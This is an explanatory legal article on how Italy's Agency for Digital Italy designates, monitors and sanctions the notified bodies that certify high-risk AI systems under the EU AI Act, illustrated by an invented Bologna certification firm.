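# AgID as Italy's notifying authority under the EU AI Act

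## What a notifying authority does and why Italy chose AgID

The Agency for Digital Italy (Agenzia per l'Italia digitale, AgID) is Italy's notifying authority under the EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. It is a government agency dating from 2012 that works mainly on digitalising public administration. The Act governs artificial intelligence across the European Union and applies its strictest requirements to high-risk AI systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use in fields listed in Annex III, such as recruitment or policing. Others are high-risk because they form part of a product, such as a lift or a medical device, that is already regulated by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. Before a company sells a high-risk system, it must be checked against the requirements in a conformity assessment. Often the company does this assessment alone, but in some cases an outside organisation,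 called a notified body, must do it. Each member state therefore needs a notifying authority to decide which organisations are qualified, notify them to the European Commission and monitor them afterwards.

### Two routes to market

Under the AI Act, a provider is whoever develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name. A provider that wants to sell software for ranking job applicants follows a procedure called internal control, because recruitment is on the Annex III list. It verifies that its quality management system meets the Act, checks its technical documentation against the requirements on matters such as data quality and human oversight, and confirms that it designed the system as documented. Then it signs an EU declaration of conformity, affixes the CE marking, registers the system and can start selling. Article 43(2) prescribes this self-assessment for seven of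 the eight fields in Annex III, including education, credit scoring, migration control and the courts.

Where a notified body takes part, the provider submits its quality management system and technical documentation to that body. The body can demand further evidence or run its own tests. It gets access to the training and test data where relevant, and can ask for access to the model itself if all other checks prove insufficient. If the provider passes, it receives a certificate valid for up to four years for an Annex III system, or up to five for a system in a regulated product. The body also audits the provider periodically.

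Biometrics is the only Annex III field that can require a notified body, according to the recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI, the July 2026 amendment to the AI Act (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). The field covers remote biometric identification (such as finding a person in a crowd by their face), biometric categorisation and emotion recognition. Under Article 43(1), reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's redline *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the provider of such a system may choose self-assessment only if it has applied harmonised standards, or common specifications where these are available. Harmonised standards are technical standards that European standardisation organisations write at the Commission's request, and a system that follows them is presumed to comply. Common specifications are a substitute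 adopted by the Commission itself. The provider must use a notified body if neither exists or if it has applied the standard only in part. It must also use one for any part of a standard that the Commission has published with a restriction.

The amount of biometric work for notified bodies, and so for AgID, depends on how soon standards are ready. The EU legislature cited their late arrival as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties to December 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. If there are still no usable standards or common specifications for biometrics in December 2027, no provider launching a high-risk biometric system will be able to self-assess it. Once the standards exist, a provider that applies them in full can self-assess without an outside check.

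For AI in regulated products, the provider uses whatever procedure the product's own law prescribes, and the AI Act's requirements become part of that procedure. If lift safety law requires an outside inspection of a lift, the same inspection covers the lift's AI safety component. Eleven product laws now work this way, including those on toys, radio equipment, pressure equipment and medical devices. The Omnibus removed machinery from this group and left AI in machines to machinery law.

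Not every high-risk AI component in a product needs a notified body. Some product laws allow a manufacturer that has applied harmonised standards to assess its own product. The amended Article 43(3), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, keeps this option only if the manufacturer has also applied standards or common specifications covering all of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A system that falls under both a product law and Annex III follows the product law's procedure.

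### When a public authority does the assessment

A provider can normally choose any notified body in the EU. But if it intends a biometric system for police, immigration or asylum authorities, Article 43(1) makes the market surveillance authority, which supervises AI systems once they are on the market, act as the notified body.

In Italy this is the data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali. The Garante reached this conclusion itself in *Parere su uno schema di decreto legislativo di adeguamento della normativa interna* (2026), its opinion of 14 July on the draft Italian implementing decree, and raised a practical problem. The AI Act obliges notified bodies to carry liability insurance unless the member state assumes liability or is itself directly responsible for the assessment. The Garante made its favourable opinion conditional on the government stating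 which of these options applies. This matters because a wrong assessment of a police face-recognition system could harm a great many people, and someone would have to compensate them.

The Garante would assess these systems before sale and supervise them afterwards, so it would be reviewing its own work, an issue it did not raise. AgID is responsible for auditing notified bodies, and Article 13 of the government's June 2026 draft, *Schema di decreto legislativo*, neither exempts the Garante nor provides a procedure for auditing it. The draft does not make clear whether a government agency may audit an independent authority in this way.

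Under another special case added by the Omnibus, the Commission's AI Office now supervises AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into very large online platforms or search engines. If such a system is high-risk and needs an outside assessment, the AI Office is responsible for that assessment. The Commission must entrust the work to a notified body designated under the Act, which acts on the Commission's behalf and collects its fee from the provider. National authorities such as AgID therefore still control which bodies are designated, even where they have no authority over the systems being assessed.

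### From the Commission down to the system

A buyer of a certified AI system cannot inspect it, so the buyer relies on a chain of checks. The provider declares that the system complies. A notified body has examined the provider's evidence and certified the system. AgID has assessed that body, designated it and notified it to the Commission and the other member states. The Commission keeps the public database of notified bodies, NANDO, and can challenge a body whose competence it doubts. Since certificates are valid throughout the EU, a careless designation by AgID would put badly checked systems on the market in other member states as well as in Italy.

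AgID's role comes from Article 20 of Law 132/2025, Italy's framework law on AI, published in the Gazzetta Ufficiale as *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025). The article designates AgID and the National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN) as the two national authorities for AI and names AgID as the notifying authority under Article 70 of the AI Act. AgID defines the procedures for notifying, assessing, accrediting and monitoring the organisations that verify AI systems.

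The word "accreditation" in that list is awkward because under EU law each country has a single accreditation body, and Italy's is Accredia. Article 4 of the June draft drops the word and, in the AI Act's own wording, makes AgID responsible for assessing, designating, notifying and monitoring conformity assessment bodies. Article 13 gives AgID the powers it needs for those tasks and lets it adopt implementing rules in its field and use Accredia for assessment and monitoring. The final text is Legislative Decree 179/2026, and Studio Cataldi's *L'attuazione italiana dell'AI Act*, a commentary by the jurist Cristina Mingo, confirms that AgID's role as notifying authority remains in Article 13.

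Neither the law nor the decree explains why Italy chose AgID. One likely reason is that AgID had done similar work for years. It supervises the firms that issue qualified electronic signatures and grants them their status based on reports from outside conformity assessment bodies. Law 132/2025 also adds the new functions to the agencies' existing ones, which was quicker than founding a new authority.

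The other authorities deal with AI systems and the companies behind them. The table follows Article 20 of the law and Article 5 of the draft decree. Studio Cataldi describes the same division in the published decree.

| Authority | Role under the AI Act | Field |
|---|---|---|
| AgID | Notifying authority | Conformity assessment bodies, before and after notification |
| ACN | Market surveillance authority and single contact point for the EU | AI systems in general, where no other authority is competent |
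| Bank of Italy | Market surveillance authority | High-risk systems used in lending and banking services |
| CONSOB, the securities regulator | Market surveillance authority | High-risk systems used in investment services |
| IVASS, the insurance regulator | Market surveillance authority | High-risk systems used in insurance |
| Garante | Market surveillance authority; notified body for some biometric systems | High-risk systems in law enforcement, border management, justice and democratic processes |

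The decree's only real addition is the Garante. Article 20 of the law had left the Garante's existing powers intact but had not named it as a market surveillance authority.

If an emotion-recognition system with a valid certificate proved defective, ACN would pursue the provider and could order it to correct the system or take it off the market. AgID would investigate the notified body that issued the certificate, and could fine it or restrict or withdraw its designation. Each would need the other's findings, so Article 7 of the *Schema di decreto legislativo* requires AgID and the market surveillance authorities to make information-sharing agreements. AI inside regulated products involves more parties, because the ministries and other bodies that supervise those products keep their role and ACN has to coordinate with them.

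### Article 28 and the case of a government agency

Article 28 of the AI Act sets out how a member state must organise its notifying authority. The Omnibus added two paragraphs on joint procedures with product law but left the original seven from 2024, including the conditions on impartiality, unchanged. The authority must have no conflict of interest with conformity assessment bodies, and the people who assess a body may not decide on its notification. The authority may not offer any activity that conformity assessment bodies perform, or consultancy on a commercial or competitive basis. It must keep the information it obtains confidential and have enough competent staff, with expertise in fields such as information technology, AI and law, including fundamental rights.

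AgID already satisfies part of this. Neither the law nor the draft decree gives it a certification business, so it does not compete with the bodies it supervises. It is less clear how AgID will separate the people who assess those bodies from the people who decide whether to notify them. Article 13 of the draft refers to Article 28 of the AI Act, which binds AgID directly, but adds no rule on how the agency should divide its staff. AgID could add one in the implementing rules it has the power to adopt. If it left the assessments to Accredia and made only the decisions, the two roles would already be largely separate.

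The staffing requirement is harder to meet. According to the government's technical report on the draft, *Relazione tecnica* (2026), the authorities must carry out their new tasks with the people, equipment and money they already have. An agency can therefore meet Article 28 only if it already employs enough people who understand both machine learning and product certification, or can move them from other work. Each skill is scarce, and few people have both.

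AgID's other duties under Law 132/2025 complicate its role as notifying authority. Under Article 20, it must promote innovation and the development of AI. Under Article 19, the prime minister's office uses AgID to coordinate and monitor the national AI strategy. AgID must also work with ACN to set up and run the regulatory sandbox, a controlled environment in which companies develop and test AI systems under official supervision before selling them.

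AgID's promotion of AI companies and AI use does not in itself breach Article 28 of the AI Act, because the article prohibits conflicts of interest with conformity assessment bodies. Its role in the sandbox comes closer to a breach. Under Article 28 of the Italian draft, a working group with equal numbers of AgID and ACN members selects the projects, approves the testing plans, and monitors development and validation, including through audits and checks of regulatory compliance. This resembles part of a notified body's work, though the group does it as a public service and not as a business.

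A company leaving the sandbox can obtain an exit report from the competent authority, and under Article 57(7) of the AI Act notified bodies must take the report positively into account to speed up their assessment. In Italy, the report may come from AgID, which can also suspend a notified body's designation. A notified body with doubts about a system might therefore hesitate to contradict AgID's report. This risk is inferred from the rules, not from a reported case. Separating AgID's sandbox staff from its notification staff would largely remove the problem, but the draft's articles on notification and on running the sandbox do not require that separation.

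While parliament was debating the bill that became Law 132/2025, opposition parties objected to entrusting AI to two agencies that answer to the government, and called for an independent authority. The Garante had put itself forward in March 2024, citing its competence and independence. The texts adopted since then lend the critics some support. Article 20 places a coordination committee in the prime minister's office, made up of the heads of AgID, ACN and the government's digital transformation department. Under the *Schema di decreto legislativo*, this committee can issue common guidance for the authorities' agreements and guidelines, and it sets the sandbox's priorities and the order in which companies enter. On the critics' view, a government eager to see Italian AI products on the market could press AgID to approve certifiers quickly and tolerate weak ones, and the agency's leadership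 would be badly placed to refuse.

The government kept its two agencies, and the wording of the AI Act gives it a fairly good legal defence. Article 70 requires national authorities to exercise their powers independently, impartially and without bias. This is a standard of conduct, which a government agency can in principle meet. Where the EU legislature wanted guaranteed institutional independence, it wrote that into the Act. For high-risk systems in law enforcement, border management, justice and democratic processes, which Italy's decree gives to the Garante, Article 74(8) requires either a data protection authority or a body subject to the same conditions of independence. The Act has no matching clause for notifying authorities.

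The defence is stronger for AgID than for ACN. ACN investigates and fines the companies and public offices that supply or use AI, which makes it an obvious target for political pressure. AgID's decisions concern a small number of certification firms. The Garante assesses biometric systems for police and immigration authorities, where the state has the most interest in a lenient check. The remaining pressure on AgID comes from its own mandate to promote AI, and would exist even if ministers never intervened.

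In 2026, the Garante did not reopen the question of AgID's status. Its July opinion found the draft decree broadly consistent with the AI Act and Law 132/2025. The opinion's conditions concerned liability, the Garante's power to issue guidelines, the procedure for the fines it imposes and its participation in sandbox projects that involve personal data.

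## How a body applies, is assessed and is notified

Esempio Srl, an invented company in Bologna, audits information security for private clients. It wants to become a notified body for biometric AI so that it can certify face-recognition and emotion-recognition systems that their providers cannot assess themselves. It cannot certify police, immigration or asylum systems, because the Garante assesses those. Articles 29 to 33 of the AI Act set out what Esempio has to do.

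### What goes into the application

Under Article 29, a company applies to the notifying authority of the country where it is established. Esempio is established in Italy, so it must apply to AgID. It could not apply to a faster or more lenient authority abroad without setting up a company there. A successful application to AgID would still let it work for providers across the EU.

The application describes the assessment work Esempio wants to do, the types of AI system it wants to assess and the procedure, or "module", it would follow. For biometric systems in Annex III, the procedure is to examine the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. The description limits what the company can later certify. If Esempio applied only for emotion recognition, it would have to go back to AgID before taking on a face-recognition client.

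Esempio must also prove that it meets the requirements in Article 31. It can attach a certificate from the national accreditation body confirming that it meets them. Without one, it must send AgID all the documents needed to verify its compliance and to monitor it in later years. If Esempio is already designated under another EU product law, it also adds the documents for that designation.

### What Esempio must prove

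A notified body must be established under the law of a member state and have legal personality, as a limited company does. An informal network of experts would not qualify. As a private firm, Esempio must also take out appropriate liability insurance. The Act sets no minimum amount of cover, but AgID could set one in its implementing rules.

Esempio will probably lose some business by meeting the independence requirements. It must be independent of the provider it assesses, of the provider's competitors and of anyone else with an economic interest in the system. The company, its top managers and its assessors may not take part in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, except that the company may use assessed systems it needs for its own operations. Article 31 specifically names consultancy as a conflict. Many certification firms earn money by preparing clients for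 audits, and if Esempio advises AI companies on complying with the Act, it must stop. Moving the advisers to a sister company might not be enough, because Esempio must also organise itself to safeguard its impartiality, and AgID could reasonably ask who owns both firms.

The competence requirement is the hardest to meet. Esempio needs permanent access to enough administrative, technical, legal and scientific staff who know the relevant types of AI system, the data and computing behind them, and the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Its current auditors can check whether a client follows its own security procedures. To assess a face-recognition system, they would also have to judge whether the training data represent the people the system will scan, whether error rates differ between groups, and whether the human operator can realistically overrule a false match.

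Esempio may see a provider's training data and model, so Article 31 requires it to have suitable cybersecurity and documented confidentiality procedures that also cover its committees, subsidiaries and subcontractors. Its assessment procedures must take account of the provider's size and the system's complexity, so that a start-up faces less paperwork than a multinational.

Under Article 32, if a company meets harmonised standards for conformity assessment bodies whose references the Commission has published for the AI Act, authorities presume that it satisfies the Article 31 requirements that those standards cover.

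Few small companies will have all the necessary skills in-house, so Esempio might pay a university laboratory to test whether a printed photograph or a mask can fool a system. Article 33 allows this if the provider agrees. Esempio must make sure the laboratory meets the requirements of Article 31, inform AgID and take full responsibility for the laboratory's work. It must keep the documents on the laboratory's qualifications and work available to AgID for five years after the subcontract ends. Article 31 also requires Esempio to have enough internal competence to evaluate the work outsiders do on its behalf.

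### AgID's decision

AgID can notify a body only if the body satisfies Article 31 of the AI Act. Article 13 of the *Schema di decreto legislativo*, the June draft, leaves AgID to define the procedure and sets no deadline for its decision. The deadline would therefore come from Law 241/1990, Italy's general law on administrative procedure. It gives a public authority 30 days unless the authority's own rules set a longer limit, normally up to 90 days. Thirty days is very short for an assessment of this kind, so AgID will probably need a longer limit.

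Under the same law, AgID would have to send Esempio its reasons before refusing the application, and Esempio would have ten days to respond. If AgID still refused, Esempio could challenge the decision in the administrative courts.

If the decision is favourable, AgID notifies the Commission and the other 26 member states through the NANDO database. The notification covers the assessment activities, the module, the types of AI system and the proof of competence. If there is no accreditation certificate, AgID must also give them documentary evidence to support its own assessment of Esempio's competence and explain how it will monitor the company.

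Esempio cannot start work yet. Under Article 30(4), the Commission and the other member states have two weeks to object if the notification includes an accreditation certificate and two months if it relies on documentary evidence. A single objection stops the process. The Commission must then consult the member states concerned and the company without delay, and decide whether the authorisation is justified. The Act sets no deadline for that decision.

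If nobody objects, Esempio can act as a notified body. The Commission gives it an identification number and lists it in NANDO. The number appears next to the CE marking on systems that Esempio has assessed, so a buyer can trace a certificate to the company that issued it.

The table compares the two ways of proving competence, assuming that AgID sends its notification on 1 March 2027.

| Stage | With an accreditation certificate | Without one |
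|---|---|---|
| Before the application | Accredia assesses Esempio against Article 31 | Esempio collects its own evidence |
| AgID's examination | AgID checks that the certificate covers the work applied for, and decides | AgID examines the evidence on every requirement, and decides |
| Content of the notification | Certificate and details of the work | Evidence of competence, monitoring arrangements and details of the work |
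| Objection period | Two weeks | Two months |
| Earliest start if nobody objects | Mid-March 2027 | Start of May 2027 |

Accreditation therefore saves about six weeks at the end, but Esempio first has to obtain the certificate. This normally involves a review of documents, visits to the company's offices and observation of its auditors at work, which could easily take longer than six weeks. The time saved overall depends on how much of the same work AgID would otherwise have to do, and how quickly it could do it.

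### May AgID use Accredia, or must it?

Article 28(2) of the AI Act lets a member state decide that its national accreditation body will carry out the assessment and monitoring. Article 13(5) of the Italian draft leaves the choice to AgID, which "may" use that body for both tasks, in accordance with Regulation 765/2008, the EU law on accreditation. The draft identifies the body through a ministerial decree of 22 December 2009, which designated Accredia.

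The government's explanation supports the reading that AgID can choose whether to use the accreditation body. In the explanatory report printed in the Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026), the government wrote that AgID may "in any case" use that body, as Article 28 provides. This would leave AgID free to require accreditation from every applicant, do all the assessments itself or choose case by case. The government sent the draft to parliament on 3 July 2026, before AgID's opinion had arrived, so the committees began examining it without knowing which arrangement the agency preferred.

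The "may" affects Esempio less than it seems to, because Article 29 allows any applicant to submit an accreditation certificate if it has one. Esempio could therefore apply to Accredia on its own initiative, if Accredia accredits this kind of work. If Accredia does not, Regulation 765/2008 would let Esempio apply to another member state's accreditation body. AgID would have to accept the certificate as evidence of competence, because the regulation obliges national authorities to recognise certificates from accreditation bodies that have passed a peer evaluation by their European counterparts. AgID would still decide whether to notify Esempio.

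The main argument for using Accredia is its expertise. It assesses certification bodies daily, and AgID already relies on accredited bodies when it supervises electronic signatures. Accredia has also prepared for the AI Act. Its observatory's study, *Norme tecniche e valutazione della conformità accreditata* (2024), worked through three trial cases, two in biomedicine and one simulating the use of a quality management standard in a public administration. The study predicted that accreditation would become central wherever the Act requires a notified body. Accredia has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the two-week objection period shows that the EU legislature also gives accreditation considerable weight.

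AgID also has a financial reason to leave the assessment to Accredia. The *Relazione tecnica* gives the agency no new money or staff for its tasks, whereas Accredia charges the bodies it assesses. Article 13(4) of the draft makes notified bodies pay for AgID's checks that they still meet the requirements, but it does not expressly cover the first assessment. If AgID did the first assessment itself without a fee, it would have to cover the cost from its own budget. Applicants might prefer this, because a small company that expects only a few biometric clients may hesitate to pay for accreditation. Italy could then have fewer applicants if accreditation were required.

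The argument for having AgID do the assessments itself is that it would keep control over them. AgID is responsible for each notification, and it must be able to recognise a weak assessment whoever carried it out. If it receives finished certificates from Accredia for years, it may never learn enough to question one. Biometric systems also raise issues that ordinary product certification seldom covers, such as discrimination and the right to privacy. Accredia's long experience does not necessarily cover these issues, and it would have to find suitable experts in the same small labour market as AgID.

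On balance, it makes more sense for Accredia to do the technical assessment and AgID to decide. With no extra staff and probably few applicants, AgID would struggle to justify building its own full assessment service. It would still need a few specialists who can read Accredia's reports critically and send them back when necessary.

The published decree keeps AgID's role in Article 13, but it has 54 articles where the draft had 51, and a small change to the wording of paragraph 5 would make the option an obligation. Anyone planning an application should check that paragraph in the Gazzetta Ufficiale.

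It is also unclear whether AgID and Accredia have signed an agreement. Article 13(5) of the draft does not require one, and the government's explanation of the paragraph does not mention one. Italian ministries have had formal agreements with Accredia for notifying bodies under several product laws, and AgID could use these as a model. Without written terms, an applicant would not know whether AgID might repeat Accredia's checks, and the two organisations could disagree about who must act when a body's standards fall.

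### What "accreditation" by AgID can mean

Law 132/2025 complicates this division of work by including "accreditation" in its list of AgID's functions. Accredia (2026) itself repeated the word in slides for a conference on calibration.

Under Regulation 765/2008, only a national accreditation body can attest that a conformity assessment body meets the requirements for a specific activity. In Italy, that body is Accredia. AgID therefore cannot issue accreditation certificates in the Regulation's sense, and an AgID document called an accreditation certificate would not qualify an applicant for the two-week objection period. The wording of Italian law cannot change this, because an EU regulation prevails over conflicting national law.

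Parliament probably used the word "accreditamento" loosely. In Italian administrative law, it often means that a public authority recognises a private operator as fit for a task. Regions accredit private clinics in this way, and AgID used to accredit companies that stored electronic records for public offices. In this sense, the word in Law 132/2025 means roughly what the AI Act calls designation. The draft decree supports this reading because it reserves the term for Accredia.

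On a more ambitious reading, AgID could set the criteria by which Accredia accredits AI assessors. Regulation 765/2008 allows accreditation to include additional sector-specific requirements, so AgID could contribute some, for example on how assessors test biometric systems for bias. It could not use them to lower or replace the requirements of Article 31.

### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 accreditation is not enough

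A different accreditation for AI is already available in Italy and is easy to confuse with the one Esempio needs. Accredia's *Circolare tecnica DC N° 08/2026* (19 February 2026) sets out how certification bodies can be accredited to certify AI management systems under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. It applies to bodies working under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for organisations that audit management systems.

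Esempio already audits management systems, so this would be a natural next step, but a notified body has to assess the AI system itself. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, division of responsibilities and handling of risk. It does not establish that a particular product meets the AI Act. A company could have excellent procedures and still sell a face-recognition system that fails too often on people with darker skin.

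ISO/IEC 42001 certification is voluntary, and a company can offer it without being notified, whereas a certificate under the AI Act is a legal condition for selling certain systems and only a notified body can issue it. Accreditation under ISO/IEC 17021-1 to certify against ISO/IEC 42001 does not attest that Esempio meets Article 31, so it is not the accreditation certificate that Article 29 refers to. Even with the right accreditation, Esempio would become a notified body only after AgID had notified it and the objection period had passed.

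The ISO/IEC 42001 accreditation would still help, because a notified body also examines the provider's quality management system. Esempio could use the accreditation as evidence that its staff know how to audit a company that develops AI, but would have to prove separately that they can assess the technology.

### Bodies already notified under product laws

Under Article 43(3) of the AI Act, a body already notified under one of the product laws in Section A of Annex I, such as one that certifies medical devices, can also check the AI in those products against the Act's high-risk requirements. It must first pass an extra check against four paragraphs of Article 31. These require it to be independent of the provider and its competitors, to take no part in developing AI systems or advising on them, to have professional integrity and competence in the field, and to have enough staff with knowledge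 of AI. The product law covers the other requirements, such as legal personality and insurance.

Article 43(3) places this check within the notification procedure of the product law. In Italy, the Ministry of Health handles that procedure for medical devices, and the Ministry of Enterprises handles it for products such as lifts and pressure equipment. AgID is not the obvious authority to carry out the check, even though Law 132/2025 gives it functions concerning the organisations that verify AI systems in general. The draft decree requires AgID to cooperate with the sectoral authorities but does not give it a vote on their notifications.

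A weakness of this arrangement is that the assessors may include no one who can judge a body's knowledge of machine learning. The Ministry of Health knows how to judge whether the body understands clinical evidence, and under the EU medical devices regulation it is joined by a team that normally consists of one Commission expert and two from other member states. The ministry could also ask AgID or Accredia for help, which would be sensible because the body may go on to certify software that reads scans for signs of cancer.

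Some bodies will want to be designated under both the AI Act and a product law. Before the Digital Omnibus, they could reuse documents from an existing designation but had no right to a joint procedure. The Omnibus added paragraphs to Article 28 that let a body submit a single application and undergo a single assessment for both laws, if the product law also provides for this. The option is open to new applicants and to bodies already designated under a product law.

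Under the Commission's original proposal of November 2025, existing product-law bodies would send the single application to the authority responsible under the product law, so a medical-device certifier would apply to the Ministry of Health, not AgID. These bodies would have 18 months to apply for designation under the AI Act. The proposal also included a list of codes for types of AI system, so that authorities in all member states would describe a body's scope in the same way. Parliament and the member states negotiated changes to the proposal, so the adopted regulation sets the final deadline and place of filing.

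In Italy, the single procedure requires AgID and the ministries to agree on who examines what. The government approved its draft decree on 10 June 2026, before the Omnibus became law, and Article 13 of the draft contains only the general duty to cooperate. AgID could settle the details in agreements with the ministries or in its implementing rules. Esempio would gain nothing from the single procedure, because it has no product-law designation and biometric systems in Annex III are not regulated products. A medical-device certifier that wanted to compete with Esempio for face-recognition work could use its existing documents in its application, but it would also have to show AgID that it understands biometrics.

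## How AgID monitors, restricts and fines notified bodies

A designation under the AI Act has no expiry date. Once Esempio Srl appears in NANDO, it can certify face-recognition systems for years without applying to AgID again, so AgID has to check for itself whether the company is still fit for the work. If it is not, the AI Act prescribes most of what happens next. The Italian powers and fines come from Decree 179/2026, which took effect on 23 October 2026, according to Studio Cataldi. The decree's fines and article numbers may differ from those in the June draft.

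### Continuing duties and audits

Under Article 34 of the AI Act, Esempio must assess systems by the procedures the Act prescribes. It must spare its clients, especially small ones, unnecessary work and expense without becoming less rigorous. On request, it must give AgID all relevant documents, including those it received from providers. This lets AgID compare Esempio's report on a system with the provider's own test results and see whether the assessors overlooked a high error rate. The duty to spare clients expense makes AgID's task harder, because a body that skipped a test can claim it was protecting a start-up from needless costs.

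Article 45 also requires Esempio to tell AgID, without being asked, which certificates it has issued, refused, suspended or withdrawn, and to report any change that affects its notification. If Esempio had approved fifty systems and refused none, AgID would have a reason to look more closely, though that record would prove nothing by itself.

Esempio must also keep meeting the Article 31 requirements for notification. A small body can lose the required competence within a month if its only two biometrics specialists resign.

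Article 13(3) of the *Schema di decreto legislativo* requires AgID to monitor notified bodies continuously, through periodic and extraordinary audits. It sets no interval for the periodic audits, but AgID could set one in its implementing rules. An extraordinary audit might follow a complaint, a defect that ACN found in a certified system, or the departure of key staff. AgID may use Accredia for monitoring, as it may for the first assessment.

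The audits cover subsidiaries and subcontractors, so AgID could examine the university laboratory that tests masks and photographs for Esempio. If the laboratory were in another country, AgID would probably need the laboratory's consent or help from that country's authorities. Esempio would benefit from writing a right of access into the contract.

The draft says little about how AgID may carry out an audit. Article 15 expressly lets ACN make unannounced inspections of AI systems being tested in real-world conditions, but Article 13 has no such clause for AgID's visits to notified bodies. AgID could try to add one in its implementing rules, but a notified body might object that such an intrusive power needs a basis in the decree itself.

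The fees that notified bodies pay under Article 13(4) for AgID's checks of compliance with Article 31 follow the charging rules of Law 234/2012, Italy's general law on implementing EU legislation. The fees must reflect the actual cost of the service, the authority must publish them in advance, and the income goes to the authority that does the work. Article 13(4) does not clearly cover an audit of how Esempio handled a particular certificate, because the duty being checked comes from Article 34. One visit will often cover both kinds of check, so AgID will need a rule for dividing the bill.

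### From a failing to a withdrawal

Suppose an audit finds that Esempio accepted a provider's error rates without checking them, and that none of its remaining staff could have checked them. Article 36 of the AI Act requires AgID to investigate without delay, tell Esempio its objections and hear the company's response. If the objections hold, AgID must restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation, depending on how serious the failure is. A restriction might stop Esempio from certifying face recognition systems but let it continue certifying emotion recognition systems. A suspension would stop it from issuing new certificates until it had hired and trained new assessors. A withdrawal would end its work as a notified body under the Act.

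Under the Italian draft, AgID holds the hearing before it opens the formal procedure. Law 241/1990 then gives the company further rights in that procedure, such as access to the file and the chance to submit written arguments. Esempio could therefore defend itself twice, which protects it against a hasty decision but also gives it more time to issue doubtful certificates. Law 241/1990 allows an authority to take urgent precautionary measures before it notifies the company. It is uncertain whether AgID could use that power without first holding the hearing that Article 13(3) requires, and Esempio would surely raise the point in court.

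After deciding, AgID must immediately inform the Commission and the other member states, and within three months it must report to them on how the decision affects the certificates Esempio has issued. Esempio has ten days to tell the affected providers. AgID must also make sure somebody keeps Esempio's files, since other authorities may need them.

### What happens to the certificates

If Esempio should never have issued a certificate, AgID must order the company to suspend or withdraw it within a reasonable period that AgID sets. Esempio's other certificates can remain valid under the conditions in Article 36.

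| Event | Condition for the certificates to remain valid | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| AgID suspends or restricts the designation, and the body can put the problem right | AgID confirms within one month that the certificates pose no risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and sets a timetable for the remedy | While the suspension or restriction lasts |
| AgID suspends or restricts the designation, and freezes the body's certificates | AgID confirms that the body will issue or amend no certificates concerned, and states whether it can still look after existing ones; if it cannot, the provider names a temporary replacement within three months | While the suspension or restriction lasts |
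| AgID withdraws the designation | The authority in the provider's country confirms that the systems pose no risk, and another notified body takes immediate responsibility and finishes its assessment within 12 months | Nine months, with possible extensions of three months at a time, up to 12 months in total |
| The body stops work voluntarily | Another notified body agrees in writing to take over and completes a full assessment | Nine months |

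If AgID withdrew Esempio's designation on 1 March 2029, the company would have to tell its clients by 11 March. A client in Munich would keep its certificate until 1 December 2029 if the German authority confirmed that its system posed no risk and another notified body took the system on at once. The new body would have until 1 March 2030 to finish its assessment, so the client might need an extension to cover the last three months.

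If no other notified body could take on the provider, its certificate would lapse and it could not lawfully put more copies of the system on the market, even if nobody had found a fault in it. A provider can reduce this risk by asking early which other bodies work in its field. If its notified body plans to close, the provider has more time to prepare because the body must give at least a year's notice.

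### When the Commission steps in

Under Article 37, the Commission investigates whenever it has reason to doubt a notified body's competence. AgID must give the Commission its information on the body when asked. If the Commission finds that the body no longer meets the requirements, it asks Italy to correct the problem, if necessary by suspending or withdrawing the notification. If Italy does not, the Commission can restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation after a committee of member state representatives has voted on its draft decision.

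The Commission's power under Article 37 is a useful safeguard against a national authority that protects its own certifiers, but it may be slow to take effect. The article sets no deadline for any of the steps, and a body can keep issuing certificates in the meantime unless AgID acts.

### Orders, publicity and fines

Article 20 of the draft lets AgID fine notified bodies that breach their obligations. The government's explanatory report, printed by the Senato della Repubblica, gives examples of three kinds of breach: a lack of independence, impartiality or competence; poor assessment or certification work; and a failure to inform AgID and the EU institutions or cooperate with them.

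The last group covers more than the articles that the draft penalises. Article 23(7) covers breaches of Articles 31 and 34 of the AI Act and most of Article 33, on subcontracting. It does not mention the reports due under Article 45 or the ten-day warning to providers under Article 36. AgID could treat a missing report as a reason to restrict the designation, but it would struggle to find a fine that applies.

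AgID can also fine anyone who gives it false, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request. The same offence covers false information given to a notified body, so a provider that sent Esempio falsified test results could face a penalty. Since Article 21 also lets ACN fine providers, the two agencies will need to agree which of them handles such a case.

Article 22 gives AgID two alternatives to a fine for minor breaches. AgID can order the body to stop the breach and not repeat it, and can specify the remedy and a deadline. If the breach has already ended, AgID can publish a statement naming the body and describing the breach. A body that depends on trust might fear the statement more than a modest fine. If a body ignores an order, AgID fines it and can add up to a third to the amount for the original breach, within the legal maximum.

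AgID must set out its charges, give reasons for any penalty and publish an extract of the decision on its website. It leaves out the offender's name if publishing it would cause disproportionate harm, create a cybersecurity risk or damage a criminal investigation. Article 24 also excludes the usual Italian discount, which lets an offender close a case early by paying a third of the maximum fine or twice the minimum, whichever is less.

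The draft caps fines for breaches of a notified body's duties at €3 million or 1.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Article 99 of the AI Act sets the cap at €15 million or 3%. For small and medium-sized companies (SMEs), the cap is the lower of the fixed amount and the percentage. For misleading information, the draft keeps the EU cap of €7.5 million or 1%.

Suppose Esempio has a turnover of €20 million. The maximum fine for a breach of its duties is either €3 million or 1.5% of its turnover, which is €300,000. If Esempio belongs to a large international testing group, the higher figure applies, because the EU definition of an SME takes account of the parent company and Esempio does not qualify. If it is an independent company with 150 employees, it is an SME and the lower figure applies.

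| Breach and source of the maximum | Esempio as part of a large group | Esempio as an independent SME |
|---|---|---|
| Duties of notified bodies, June draft | €3 million | €300,000 |
| Duties of notified bodies, AI Act | €15 million | €600,000 |
| Misleading information, June draft and AI Act | €7.5 million | €200,000 |

These are maximums, and AgID must consider factors such as the gravity and duration of the breach and whether the body acted deliberately. Oddly, under the draft, the large company's maximum fine is two and a half times as high for misleading AgID as for certifying systems incompetently, while the SME's is higher for incompetence.

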